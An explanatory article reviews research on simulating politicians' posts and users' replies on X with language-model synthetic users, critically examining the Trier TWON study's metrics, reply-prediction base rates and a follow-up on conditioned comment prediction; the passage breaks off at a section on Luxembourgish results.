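# Simulating politicians' posts and citizens' replies on X with language models

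## Posts, replies and synthetic users: the basic ideas

X, known as Twitter until 2023, is a social network where people publish short public posts and reply to, like or repost the posts of others. Politicians announce positions there, news outlets link to their stories, and a far larger number of people reply to them. In the past few years, researchers have begun to simulate these exchanges with large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text that continue or answer the text they are given. A synthetic user is an LLM that a researcher has set up to write or act like a social media account. Some studies give one synthetic user a politician's post and compare its reply with the one a real person wrote. Others connect hundreds of synthetic users on an artificial platform, change something about the platform and measure how the discussion changes.

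### Who writes and who gets read

In political talk on X, agenda-setters (politicians, policy makers and news outlets) mainly start discussions, while repliers are ordinary accounts that mainly answer, like or repost. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) base their imitation of X users on this split in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*. They cite earlier findings that a small percentage of users writes most of the original content on social networks.

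The split is a simplification. Pew Research Center (2021), an American polling organisation, followed a representative sample of US adults on Twitter for three months and found that the most active quarter produced 97% of the sample's tweets. Only 14% of that group's tweets were original, while 49% were retweets and 33% were replies. So the most active users mostly react to others, and do not necessarily set the agenda. Replies made up an even larger share, about half, of tweets from people who seldom tweet, according to a separate Pew Research Center analysis.

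Attention can be much more lopsided than participation. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) covers 15,767 posts from the first eight days of March 2026. Eighty-one accounts, 1% of those taking part, drew 61.5% of all engagement, yet accounts outside the media wrote most of the posts. These figures come from one topic in one week, so they won't carry over exactly to, say, a German budget debate. Users also take part by reposting. *How Influencers and Multipliers Drive Polarization and Issue Alignment on Twitter/X* (2025) separates "influencers", whose posts others retweet most, from "multipliers", who do the most retweeting. Synthetic users that only write replies don't reproduce the multipliers' retweeting.

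Feed ranking is the rule a platform uses to decide which posts to show each user and in what order. X offers a Following feed, limited to accounts the user follows, and a default For You feed, which adds posts from other accounts. For *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), researchers set up accounts that followed comparable leading politicians from every party in the German parliament and recorded the For You feed. Politicians from the far-right AfD wrote 15.2% of politicians' tweets in that period, but their posts appeared in the feed more often than those of any other party.

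### Why simulate a platform

Recordings like the German ones show what the feed delivered, but not what the same users would have seen or written back under another ranking rule, which is often what regulators and researchers want to know. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks they pose, including risks to civic discourse. Münker and colleagues argue that evidence on such risks has to come from comparing the platform with versions of it that do not exist.

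*Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) lists obstacles to running experiments on the real platform. Most researchers have no access to the companies, the companies have commercial interests to protect, and a bad design might harm the people who have to use it. In addition, an experiment that changes some users' feeds measures the effect on each of those users separately. Public discussion arises from people reacting to each other, so changing everybody's feed might change everybody's posts as well.

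Researchers put simulations to different uses, and a simulation that is good for one may be useless for another.

The narrowest use is to predict a text, such as one user's reply to a senator's new post, given that user's past replies to similar posts. A researcher can test the prediction by withholding the real reply from the model and then comparing the two.

Explaining a collective outcome is harder. If synthetic users sort themselves into hostile camps, the simulation suggests one way the camps on the real X may have formed. It does not show that they formed that way, because quite different individual behaviour can produce the same pattern.

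When researchers forecast the effect of a change, such as a switch to a purely chronological feed, they have no recorded outcome to check against until someone makes the change. Until then, they need other evidence for the forecast, such as whether the synthetic users react to known changes as real users did. Well-written replies are weak evidence that they do, because a model could reproduce a user's style perfectly and still be wrong about when that user replies.

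### What goes into a synthetic user

An LLM produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, give the example that after "Can you come", a model will assign a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas", while after "Can you eat", "bananas" will be more likely than "home". The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because the choice is partly random, the same input can produce different replies.

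A prompt is the text given to an LLM as input. A researcher who wants the model to imitate a person can put two kinds of material in the prompt. The first is a persona, a written description of the character. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, uses the example of a 35-year-old conservative from Texas. Researchers can easily draw thousands of personas from survey data without using anyone's posts. But such a description fits many people, and the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training text, which may include caricatures of Texan conservatives.

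History-based prompting gives the model examples of what a real user wrote before, either instead of a description of that user or alongside it. For a replier, the examples would be earlier posts paired with that person's replies, followed by the new post. The examples show traits that few personas mention, such as spelling, sarcasm and a habit of replying in a few words. The method also requires a real person with a long enough record, which favours very active accounts, and that person has usually not agreed to be imitated.

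Unlike the previous two methods, fine-tuning changes the model itself. It trains a finished model further on chosen examples, here real posts and replies, adjusting the numbers inside the model so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. Researchers often use a technique called LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original ones unchanged, so it needs far less computing power.

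Fine-tuning also matters because the chat models most people know have already gone through a version of it, in which companies train them to follow instructions and produce answers that human raters like. This training makes them good assistants but may make them poor stand-ins for angry voters. Barolo notes that discussions among such models tend to drift towards consensus, whereas people on the real platforms would keep arguing.

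Synthetic users' answers can also vary too little. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model correctly described how answers to a question were split, with 70% for one option and 30% for the other. But when the researchers asked it for a single answer 200 times, it gave the more common option every time. Simulations usually ask for single answers too, with a separate request for each synthetic user. Differences between personas will restore some of the variety, but real people who fit the same persona also disagree with each other.

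### From hand-written rules to language

Researchers were simulating social life on computers long before LLMs existed. In an agent-based model, many simple simulated individuals ("agents") respond to each other, and the researcher observes the patterns that emerge. The economist Thomas Schelling used one in 1971 to study how neighbourhoods become segregated. An agent-based model of X might contain a rule such as "repost a message if its opinion is close to your own". The researcher writes the rule by hand, so anyone can read it, change it and run the model again. But the agents cannot argue, joke or misread a headline, because their messages contain no language.

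An LLM agent replaces the rule with a prompt. The program gives the model a persona or posting history, perhaps a summary of earlier events, and the posts at the top of the feed. The model returns a reply or a decision to like, repost or do nothing. This lets synthetic users write in natural language, but nobody can trace exactly why a given prompt led to a given reply. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, also point out that the training text includes published research on social networks, so synthetic users that form echo chambers may be reproducing what the model learned from papers about echo chambers.

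In one of the first LLM simulations, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the backgrounds of thousands of real American survey participants and compared the resulting "silicon samples" with the participants' own answers. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) placed 25 agents with memories and daily plans in a small simulated town. One agent had the idea of a Valentine's Day party, the agents spread invitations, and others turned up. The same year, Törnberg and colleagues combined the two ideas to simulate social media, using 500 personas based on survey data and testing three ways of ranking their feeds. The ranking that favoured posts with likes from the opposing party produced the least toxic conversation, as scored by software.

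### Plausible is not the same as accurate

These early studies used different standards of success. Park and colleagues wanted believable characters, a sensible aim for a game. Argyle and colleagues asked people to guess whether short lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans came from a human or a computer. The judges attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists to humans, so they could not tell the two kinds apart. This test measured only whether the lists looked human. Argyle and colleagues list as a separate criterion whether simulated Republicans differ from simulated Democrats in the ways real ones do.

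Münker and colleagues call the stricter standard empirical realism, meaning how closely simulated behaviour matches the recorded behaviour of the people being simulated. A reply can be fluent, on topic and human in tone but still fail this standard because the user it simulates would have written something ruder or nothing at all.

Much of the field has not applied this standard. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies of interacting LLM agents, found in a March 2025 search. In 22 of them the main test was subjective, typically a judgement that the behaviour looked believable or resembled a well-known social pattern, and 15 had no other kind of test. In some cases the judge was an LLM. One person classified all the studies, so a second reader might classify a few differently, but the overall tendency is clear.

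Their own minimum standard is modest. A test should address the mechanism or outcome the simulation is meant to inform, it should use human data or a preregistered experiment, and its result should hold up over repeated runs. Even studies with plenty of data can fail the first requirement. For a simulation of feed ranking, for example, a close match in writing style is weak evidence of validity. A better test would check whether synthetic users share posts, respond to what they see and form ties as real users do.

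Money is the main limit on repeating a simulation. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a run with 100 agents and 100,000 requests cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 with a more capable one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, but most of the studies they reviewed reported only one run.

### Scoring one reply against another

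Several automatic scores exist for the narrow task of predicting a text. Suppose a real user replied to a politician's post with "never trusted him and never will", and the synthetic user wrote "never trusted this man".

The simplest comparison counts shared words. Two of the four generated words, "never" and "trusted", occur in the real reply, which gives 0.5. The length ratio divides the generated length by the real one, which gives 4/6, or 0.67. A ratio of 1 means the lengths match, and a ratio well above 1 is a common sign of a wordy model.

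BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that comes from machine translation, extends the count to word sequences. It normally looks at single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, combines the shares that match, and lowers the score if the generated text is too short. Very short texts may have no matching triples, as in the example, which would make the whole score zero, so researchers often apply a "smoothing" correction. For simplicity, the calculation here uses only single words and pairs. Half of the generated words match, as does one of the three generated pairs ("never trusted"), so the combined share is √(1/2 × 1/3) ≈ 0.41. Multiplying this by the penalty for shortness, e^(1 − 6/4) ≈ 0.61, gives a score of 0.25.

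Now take a different generated reply, "I have always trusted him". It means the opposite.

| | "never trusted this man" | "I have always trusted him" |
|---|---|---|
| Words found in the real reply | 2 of 4 (0.50) | 2 of 5 (0.40) |
| Pairs found in the real reply | 1 of 3 (0.33) | 1 of 4 (0.25) |
| Length ratio | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| BLEU, words and pairs only | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The reply with the wrong meaning has the better length ratio and a slightly better BLEU score. A suitable reply can also get a low BLEU score. "I didn't believe a word he said" would suit this user well but shares no word with the real reply.

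Embedding distance is meant to compare texts by meaning. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The score is the distance between the two lists, and a lower score means the texts are more alike. This measure can credit a paraphrase that BLEU would miss. It can still have the "always trusted him" problem, because "always" and "never" appear in similar contexts, so a text and its opposite can have similar embeddings. The distance also depends on the model that produced the embeddings, so comparing values from studies that used different models is of little use.

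Another problem with all these scores is that they compare the synthetic reply with the one reply the person happened to write. An hour later, the same person might have written only "liar". A low score on a single reply therefore proves little. Averages over many replies are more useful, especially for comparing two ways of building a synthetic user on the same data. Some researchers also test whether a classifier can tell the synthetic replies from the human ones.

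## Members of parliament and their repliers: the Trier study

Münker and colleagues, three researchers at Trier University in Germany, presented their study at a computational linguistics conference in Rabat in March 2026. The study is part of TWON, an EU-funded project that builds "twins" of online social networks. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, such a twin should answer questions like what effects a network would have if its owners had designed it differently. The Trier researchers set out a formal model of a whole network, then built and tested one component, the synthetic users, by having a small LLM imitate members of parliament and the people who reply to them.

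### The formal model

In the model, users exchange messages in time steps. A user's state, a(t), consists of everything the user has sent or received up to step t. Three functions determine what happens next.

- The update u adds the newest messages, M(t), to the state: u(a(t), M(t)) = a(t+1).
- The behaviour b turns the state into the messages the user sends in the next step: b(a(t)) = m(t+1).
- The ranking r alters the list of incoming messages before it reaches the user: r(M(t)) = M′(t). It can reorder or drop posts, and Münker and colleagues also mention adding adverts or attaching a warning to fake news.

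Suppose a member of the German parliament posts in spring 2023 that new heating systems should run mainly on renewable energy. One of her followers has 200 new posts waiting. The ranking r puts hers at the top, leaves out 150 others and inserts an advert. The update u adds this altered list to the follower's state, and from that state b produces the reply "And who is going to pay for that?" The reply passes through the politician's own r, which may rank it below a thousand others. If it reaches her, it becomes part of her state and may influence her next post.

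The state contains only messages from the network, so the model can't account for influences such as a television debate or a high gas bill, though either might be the real reason a follower replied.

Once a researcher has a b and an r for every user, a computer can generate the discussion for any number of steps. A discourse measure, q, turns the generated messages into a number, such as the amount of hate speech. To study a new feed ranking, the researcher would run the simulation with the old r and again with the new one, and compare the two values of q.

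Two errors determine how far that comparison can be trusted. L_b is the difference between the message b predicts and the one the real person sent. L_r is the difference between the feed r predicts and the one the real person received. To measure L_r, Münker and colleagues suggest scores that are higher when the right items are near the top of the ranking. They want both errors reported with every finding from a simulation, as a kind of confidence score.

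This would clearly improve on current practice, but L_b and L_r are not margins of error for q. If synthetic users choose different words from real users but are equally hostile on average, L_b will be large even though the simulated amount of hate speech may be accurate. L_b may also be small while q is too low, because every synthetic user is slightly too polite, and this error can grow as polite replies prompt more polite replies. Readers of a simulation therefore also need to know whether the errors all go in the same direction.

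The Trier study measures only L_b. The researchers did not rebuild X's ranking or run a discussion, so they report no L_r. The update is just the history placed in the prompt.

### Which posts and replies the researchers used

The researchers collected posts from X by searching for keywords from American and German political debate in the first half of 2023. The German collection has 155,000 posts by members of the national parliament and 185,000 replies by ordinary users. The English collection has 930,000 posts and 17.8 million replies. That is about 19 replies per post, compared with about 1.2 in the German collection.

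Münker and colleagues list politicians, policy makers and news outlets as the agenda-setters in their data. But the posts they describe come from parliamentarians, and the model that writes posts takes a politician's name and party as input. The results therefore can't be extended to news outlets, which have no party and often post little more than a headline and a link.

Four filters reduced the collection:

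- Posts and replies with links to outside sources went out, because the model cannot open a link.
- So did retweets, because sharing a post does not prove agreement with it.
- The researchers dropped texts shorter than 32 characters, on the assumption that an opinion needs some room.
- Of the remaining users they kept only the most active.

Each filter is reasonable for a study of arguments, but together they narrow what counts as a reply. One-word replies to politicians, such as "Liar", are common but too short to be in the data. The filters also remove the reposts that spread a politician's message. *Agent-Based Simulations of Online Political Discussions* (Sittar, Münker and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same project, gives some idea of how active the remaining users were. Its German data covers users with more than 15 posts and 25 replies. Most people who occasionally reply to a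 politician would not qualify, and Münker and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe the most engaged participants.

A larger LLM, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), labelled the topic of each text. Sittar and colleagues, who used the same model to label topics, found that it mixed German and English topic names and that some labels were more detailed than others. They recommend cleaning up the labels by hand. The prompt for writing a post includes the topic, so inconsistent labels could make the German posting task harder.

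### Writing a politician's post

For the posting task, the prompt contains a topic and a simple persona consisting of the politician's name and party. The researchers gave this prompt to Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, first as Meta released it and then after fine-tuning it on real posts with LoRA.

For replies, the researchers used history-based prompting instead and fine-tuned a second version on real replies. All tests used ten rounds of 100 randomly chosen texts that were not in the training data. In each cell below, the first figure is for the prompted model and the second for the fine-tuned one.

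| | BLEU | Share of words that match | Length ratio | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 → 0.085 | 0.157 → 0.294 | 1.632 → 1.001 | 2.018 → 1.461 |
| English replies | 0.019 → 0.239 | 0.167 → 0.387 | 1.324 → 0.916 | 2.006 → 1.427 |
| German posts | 0.009 → 0.025 | 0.176 → 0.238 | 1.142 → 1.023 | 2.530 → 1.499 |
| German replies | 0.005 → 0.021 | 0.099 → 0.148 | 1.961 → 0.785 | 3.855 → 2.891 |

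Without fine-tuning, the model wrote English posts that were 63% too long. Fine-tuning almost entirely corrected the length and brought the wording and meaning closer to the originals in both languages. The BLEU scores remained low, as expected even for a good imitation.

The researchers also ran classifiers over the real and generated texts to see whether each generated text matched its real counterpart in traits such as tone. For English posts, fine-tuning raised the correlation for sentiment from 0.435 to 0.619. The correlation for hate speech fell from 0.327 to 0.200, but both figures varied so much between rounds that the drop may be chance. The classifiers were trained on English tweets, and the correlations for German texts were low and erratic. Münker and colleagues consider the classifiers unreliable for German, so the study has no usable measure of tone for those texts.

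The larger limitation of the posting task is that the prompt already contains the topic, which the researchers took from real posts. The model can therefore simulate how a given member would write about energy prices, but not whether she would post about them or pick immigration instead. Accounts set the agenda in large part by choosing what to post about, so a full simulation would need another component to choose topics.

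None of the scores measures factual accuracy either. Sittar and colleagues print a sample post from a simulation that used models trained in the same way. According to the post, ten Republican senators voted for the American Rescue Plan, the Biden administration's 2021 pandemic relief law. In fact, none did. The classifiers rated the post as news, neutral to positive in tone and not offensive.

### A comparison: the US Congress

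The Trier prompts for politicians contain no examples of what the politician wrote before. Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, tested how much such an example helps. They used a database of more than 3 million posts by members of Congress and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without any fine-tuning. The model received the first 20 characters of a real post and had to complete it, under three conditions:

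1. The prompt described the model as a helpful assistant.
2. The prompt gave it the name of the member of Congress.
3. The prompt gave the name and one earlier post by that member, chosen for its similarity to the post the model had to complete.

For each of 100 members, the researchers then tested how well a simple classifier could separate up to 100 generated posts from the same number of real ones. On average, detection was harder when the model was given the member's name, and harder still when it was given the earlier post. For comparison, they also tested the classifier on two sets of real posts by the same member, which should be nearly impossible to tell apart.

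With a name and an earlier post, 16 of the 100 synthetic members were hard enough to detect to meet their own yardsticks. Helm and colleagues also report that 63 were harder to detect than the largest yardstick in the group, and they describe the generated posts as "largely indistinguishable" from real ones. The 63 is a generous count, because it compares every member with the colleague whose real posts were easiest to tell apart. When each member is held to their own yardstick, the classifier still found some difference for 84 of the 100.

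The set-up also gave the model a good deal of help. The first 20 characters came from the real post, and the program used the whole real post to find the most similar earlier one. Nobody has that information when predicting a post that hasn't been written yet. The researchers also removed cases where the model refused to write, for example on the grounds that a post would defame someone. The typical member had no refusals, but one member had 95 out of 100. Leaving out refusals makes the imitation look better than it is, particularly for politicians who attack others.

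Helm and colleagues then tried a test that does not depend on wording. They had each synthetic member answer 20 questions about a bill and used the similarity between members' answers to predict their votes. Over 13 bills, the median accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.62 when they used only the real earlier posts from the prompts. But for some bills, assuming that everyone votes with their party was more accurate. The generated posts carry information about how politicians act, though much of it may reflect party membership.

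The comparison suggests that the prompted politicians in the Trier study did badly partly because the prompt gave the model so little information. It also reveals a weakness in the study's design. Because the study always used a persona for posts and a history for replies, its results can't show which kind of prompt works better.

### Writing a user's reply

In the study's most striking result, fine-tuning raised BLEU for the English replies from 0.019 to 0.239, far above the score for any other task. The fine-tuned replies were slightly too short, with a length ratio of 0.916. (The paper's text gives 1.003, but the figure in the results table is safer because it comes with its standard deviation.) In German, BLEU rose only from 0.005 to 0.021, and the replies went from twice the proper length to about a fifth too short.

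The BLEU score of 0.239 for the English replies is surprisingly high for predicting what a stranger will write under a post. In the fine-tuned English posts, 29% of words matched the original but only 10% of word pairs did, which is normal because two people writing about the same topic share vocabulary more than phrasing. In the replies, 39% of words and 24% of pairs matched. The replies' BLEU score was nearly as high as their share of matching pairs, so many runs of three and four words must have matched too.

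These averages would arise if the model reproduced about a fifth of the replies almost word for word and did poorly on the rest. The score also varied between rounds by 0.042, about what chance would produce if nearly every reply was either a near-copy or a miss. Averages can't prove this, but it is plausible because some very active accounts paste the same slogan under dozens of posts, and the filter for active users would favour them. Münker and colleagues state that the test texts were new to the model, but not whether the users were. If the model had trained on the same accounts, it could reproduce their slogans without having learned anything about how people respond to politicians.

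If that is right, the score would be accurate for those accounts and misleading for everybody else. Anyone with the data could easily check this by counting exact repeats, but the researchers have withheld the data and the fitted models to protect the users' privacy.

The gap between English and German has several possible causes. Münker and colleagues think the most likely one is that LLMs see far more English than German in their original training. Their English collection also had almost 100 times as many replies as the German one, before filtering. And BLEU counts exact matches, so it may score German lower because German word endings change more and its compounds pack several English words into one. In a follow-up, *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) used larger models, equal numbers of users per language and test users absent from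 training. They got BLEU scores of 0.083 in English and 0.095 in German, which supports an explanation that lies in the data.

### Predicting whether a user replies

In a simulation, a synthetic user must also decide whether to reply to a post. The researchers built a separate model for this decision. It uses a program that Twitter's engineers trained on tweets to turn the new post and each item in the user's history into embeddings. It then multiplies the post's embedding by that of each past item to capture how the two relate, and a final layer converts the result into a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of a reply.

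For each language, the test used 500 posts that users had answered and 500 that they had not. F1, the usual measure for such a test, combines precision (the share of "will reply" predictions that were right) and recall (the share of actual replies that the model predicted). Averaged over answered and ignored posts, F1 was 0.972 in English and 0.703 in German. Guessing would give about 0.5. (The running text gives 0.666 for German, but 0.703 agrees with the precision and recall in the table.) These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers trained the model in several rounds and reported the round that scored best on the test data.

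The equal split between answered and ignored posts matters more, because no user answers half of all posts. In English, the model recognised 97.4% of the answered posts and 97.2% of the ignored ones, so it wrongly predicted a reply to 2.8% of the ignored posts. That was only 14 mistakes among the 500 ignored posts in the test. On a real feed, ignored posts vastly outnumber answered ones, so the same error rate would produce many more mistakes for every answered post.

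Take a user who sees 10,000 posts and answers 1 in 100. The English model would catch 97 of the 100 replies. It would also predict replies to 2.8% of the 9,900 ignored posts, or about 277. Of its 374 or so "will reply" predictions, 97 would be right, which is 26%. The German model recognised 78.0% of answered posts and 63.0% of ignored ones. It would catch 78 replies and wrongly predict 3,663, so it would be right about 2% of the time. The same calculation works for other rates of replying:

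| Share of posts the user answers | English "will reply" is right | German "will reply" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (as in the test) | 97% | 68% |
| 1 in 10 | 79% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 0.2% |

Data from Twitter suggest that 1 in 100 is a sensible order of magnitude, at least for average users. The company released large samples of user activity for two public competitions. Belli, Ktena and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline*, note that users engage with only a fraction of the posts they are shown. In the 2021 sample, according to *Lightweight and scalable model for tweet engagements predictions*, replies made up 2.65% of the cases. The share of replies on an ordinary feed is probably lower, because Twitter designed that sample so that users had liked, reposted or answered about half of the posts.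 The very active repliers in the Trier data may well answer more than average.

A simulation that used the model's predictions directly would therefore produce too many replies. The simulated English user above would write almost four times as many as the real one, and the German user 37 times as many. Any measure of how heated or how long discussions become would then be wrong, even if the individual replies were realistic.

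Researchers can correct for this if they know the real reply rate. If 1 post in 100 gets a reply and the model's scores are accurate probabilities for the balanced test, a reply is more likely than not only when the score exceeds 0.99, rather than 0.5. The published results cover a single cut-off, so it is unknown how many real replies the model would still catch at 0.99.

In some of their runs, with 51 synthetic users and 30 rounds, Sittar and colleagues avoided the cut-off by using a classifier's scores only to rank the possible pairs of user and post. The program let the user in the highest-scoring pair reply. But this means the program's rules, not the users' behaviour, determine how many replies there are, so such a simulation can't show whether a new feed makes people talk more or less.

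### Is silence a decision?

The model also had to learn from examples of people not replying, but there is no record of those. Münker and colleagues assumed that a user who had not replied to a post in their collection had actively decided not to. A reply might be missing for at least three other reasons.

The most common reason for not replying is surely that the user never saw the post. Twitter's engineers faced the same problem when they prepared data for a competition. In *The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset*, Belli, Tejani and colleagues (2021) explain that likes and replies on public profiles are public, but who saw which post is not. To avoid revealing who saw what, they took posts from accounts a person followed, removed those the person had engaged with, and sampled from the rest. They called these "pseudonegatives" because the sample mixed posts people had ignored with posts they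 had never been shown. They expected a model trained on such data to perform worse than one trained on posts people really had ignored.

The user may also have replied outside the collection, which the researchers assembled by keyword, or the filters may have removed the reply. Someone who answered a senator with "liar", or with a link to a news story, could count as not having replied.

This affects how to read the 0.972. If the ignored posts came from anywhere in the English collection, a user who argues with Texan Republicans about guns might have been paired with an Oregon Democrat's post about forest roads. Telling that post from one the user answered requires only a rough idea of the user's interests. Picking out the one post the user answered from ten by the same senator in the same week would be much harder. The German score may be lower partly because answered and ignored posts would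 often have been about the same topic. According to Sittar and colleagues, the German posts in their data were mainly about the energy transition and the rise of right-wing ideology.

A missing reply can result from the user's behaviour b or from the platform's ranking r, which may have hidden the post. The Trier predictor treats every missing reply as a result of b. Suppose X rarely showed a certain user posts from the opposing party in 2023, and the data contain no replies by that user to such posts. The predictor learns that the user ignores them. If a researcher then simulates a new feed that shows everyone more posts from the other side, the synthetic user will ignore those too, because the predictor has learned the effect of the old feed as part of the user's behaviour. The researcher may wrongly conclude that the new feed makes no difference. To avoid this, researchers would need a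 record of what appeared on people's screens, from the platform or from users who agree to share it.

### The three recommendations

Münker and colleagues first recommend that researchers test the realism of every component before running a simulation and interpret the results accordingly. The reply predictor shows that the test conditions must also resemble those of the simulation. Its score on a balanced sample is little indication of how well it would perform on a feed where nearly every post goes unanswered. The study tested only single posts and single replies. In a longer exchange, synthetic users would respond to each other's text, and the study did not test whether they would keep to their positions or stay on topic.

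The second recommendation is to run simulations in the setting their components were built and tested for. A model fitted to American repliers should not be used to simulate German ones, and one fitted to energy policy may fail on immigration. This is hard to follow even within one project. The simulation by Sittar and colleagues is a case study of German elections, but the models that generated its posts and replies have names ending in "en", apparently for English, and the sample post about the American Rescue Plan is in English. Taken strictly, the recommendation would also rule out forecasts for a feed ranking that no platform has tried.

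The third is to fine-tune, because prompting alone is often not enough. The evidence for this model is good, since fine-tuning improved BLEU, the share of matching words and embedding distance in all four combinations of task and language. But the model has only 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and the researchers tested no larger one. A much larger model might make better use of the same history of posts and replies, so we can't tell from the study whether prompting fails in general or only with small models.

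## Predicting one person's next reply

In the Trier study, a generated reply could score well because the model had captured the individual user, or only because it had learned what replies on X usually look like. Schwager and colleagues, including all three Trier researchers, designed their follow-up to distinguish these explanations. In their task, which they call conditioned comment prediction, the model gets a post and some information about a user and has to write that user's reply. They varied the information about the user and compared the generated replies with the real ones each time.

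### Users the model has never seen

For the English data, the researchers started from 100 politically active accounts that had recently replied to US politicians. They collected up to 3,200 tweets and replies from each of the accounts that these 100 followed. The resulting data went well beyond politics, and the printed examples include posts about a bereavement and an office meeting. The German data come from a keyword search like the one in the Trier study. For Luxembourgish, the researchers used comments under articles on the website of RTL, Luxembourg's main news broadcaster, where moderators remove abuse.

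For each language, the training set has 3,800 users and the test set has 650, with no user in both. Each user had at least four recorded exchanges, each made up of a post and the user's reply to it. The model had to predict the user's last reply and could see up to 29 earlier exchanges. If a test user pastes the same slogan under every post, the model can still reproduce it, but only by finding it in those earlier exchanges.

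The researchers compared four conditions:

- **Nothing.** The model sees the new post and a general instruction to comment on it.
- **Biography.** A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, reads the user's earlier replies and writes a profile of who the user is, how they write, what they believe and how they argue. The small model then plays this person.
- **History.** The model sees the earlier exchanges themselves, in a format that makes it look as if the model had written the user's replies.
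- **Both.**

This test is favorable to biographies. The profile can run to 1,000 tokens and draws on the user's own words, so it contains far more than a typical persona based on age, state and party.

The three models, Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral, each have 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote five replies per test user, before and after fine-tuning. All five runs used the same 650 users, so the small variation between runs reflects only randomness in the generated text. The scores might vary more with a different set of 650 users.

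### Biographies compared with histories

Schwager and colleagues compared the four conditions using Llama and the English data. Each cell below gives the figure before fine-tuning, then the figure after. The embedding distance here runs from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the earlier study's because the two studies used different embedding models.

| What the model knew | Length ratio | BLEU | Embedding distance |
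|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.418 → 1.000 | 0.004 → 0.076 | 0.615 → 0.418 |
| Biography | 4.907 → 0.935 | 0.005 → 0.079 | 0.513 → 0.407 |
| History | 1.118 → 1.094 | 0.054 → 0.077 | 0.428 → 0.399 |
| Both | 1.110 → 0.961 | 0.053 → 0.083 | 0.420 → 0.397 |

Before fine-tuning, giving Llama only a biography of the user worked badly. Its replies were closer in meaning to the real ones but 4.9 times as long, even longer than with no information about the user. A description of someone's politics doesn't show that replies on X are often only half a line. With the user's history, the replies were only 1.1 times the real length and BLEU was ten times higher.

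A common way to build synthetic users is to give a chat model a written persona, but Schwager and colleagues advise against it. When no real histories are available, they suggest adding generic example replies so that the model at least gets the format right, though they did not test this.

After fine-tuning, the choice between a history and a biography matters much less. A history still does better on embedding distance (0.399 against 0.407). Adding a biography to the history lowers the distance by another 0.002 and raises BLEU from 0.077 to 0.083. Schwager and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model can infer the relevant traits from the history, so writing a biography as well is hardly worthwhile. However, histories can lead a model to exaggerate a user's traits.

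### How much of this is the person?

Fine-tuning without any information about the user reduced the embedding distance from 0.615 to 0.418. Adding both the user's biography and history reduced it to 0.397. Fine-tuning alone therefore accounted for 0.197 of the total improvement of 0.218, or 90%. The model improved mostly by learning how people on the platform reply, rather than by learning about the particular person.

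This split depends on the order of the steps. Without fine-tuning, the history alone cut the distance from 0.615 to 0.428. Some of that gain may not come from personal information, because a history also shows the model what replies on X look like in general. Once the model had learned that from other users, a history cut the distance by only 0.019. A test with a stranger's history in the prompt would separate the two effects more directly.

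The small remainder supports only limited conclusions. The post largely determines many replies, and the researchers do not estimate the highest score a perfect imitation could reach. Embedding distance can also miss a reversed opinion, so a model could get a user's views right more often without changing the average much.

Still, a simulation of 1,000 such users may be closer to 1,000 versions of an average replier. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), which tested LLMs on long records of people's behaviour, found a similar pattern. Among real users, the typical distance between one person's own actions was about 29% of the distance between different people. Among simulated users it was 70% to 87%, so they were much harder to tell apart by their actions. That would be a serious problem for a study of polarisation, which depends on how people differ.

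### More history helps, up to a point nobody has found

Schwager and colleagues also varied the number of past exchanges from 0 to 29. Without fine-tuning, the model needed about five before its replies settled at a sensible length. The fine-tuned model's replies were about the right length even with no history.

Its word overlap with the real replies kept rising as the history grew to the 29-exchange limit, apart from some erratic results near the end, where there were few test cases. The best history length may therefore be well above 29 exchanges. But only active users have long histories, so some of the rise may be due to active users being easier to predict.

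### A success and a failure

One of the English posts complains that Skittles, the sweets, have "gone completely woke" and mentions a drag queen. The real user replied that they had "never really liked Skittles. Now I know why", and added "Pathetic". The unadapted Llama model, given both the user's biography and history, called the post's author a loser, and its reply had an embedding distance of 0.27 from the real one. The fine-tuned model wrote "Now I know why I never liked them", at a distance of 0.08. This matched the real reply's opinion, target and even phrasing. The researchers don't print the user's history, so readers can't tell whether this person often writes "now I know why" or the model made a lucky guess.

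Another post is a complaint about "another meeting that could have been an email". The real user sympathised, with a laughing emoji and "Story of my life". The unadapted model's reply was also sympathetic, calling this annoying (0.22). After fine-tuning, the model wrote "You should be grateful you have a job" (0.58). This is a believable reply on X, short and rude like many real ones, but it has the wrong attitude for this user. Training on thousands of other people's replies may have made a scolding tone more likely, though one example can't establish that.

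Some successful predictions reflect little knowledge of the person. When a user announced a father's death, the fine-tuned model generated condolences similar to the real reply, but almost anyone would have replied that way.

### When form improves and meaning gets worse

In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning made the replies look more like real comments but made them less like real comments in meaning. Schwager and colleagues call this a decoupling of form and content.

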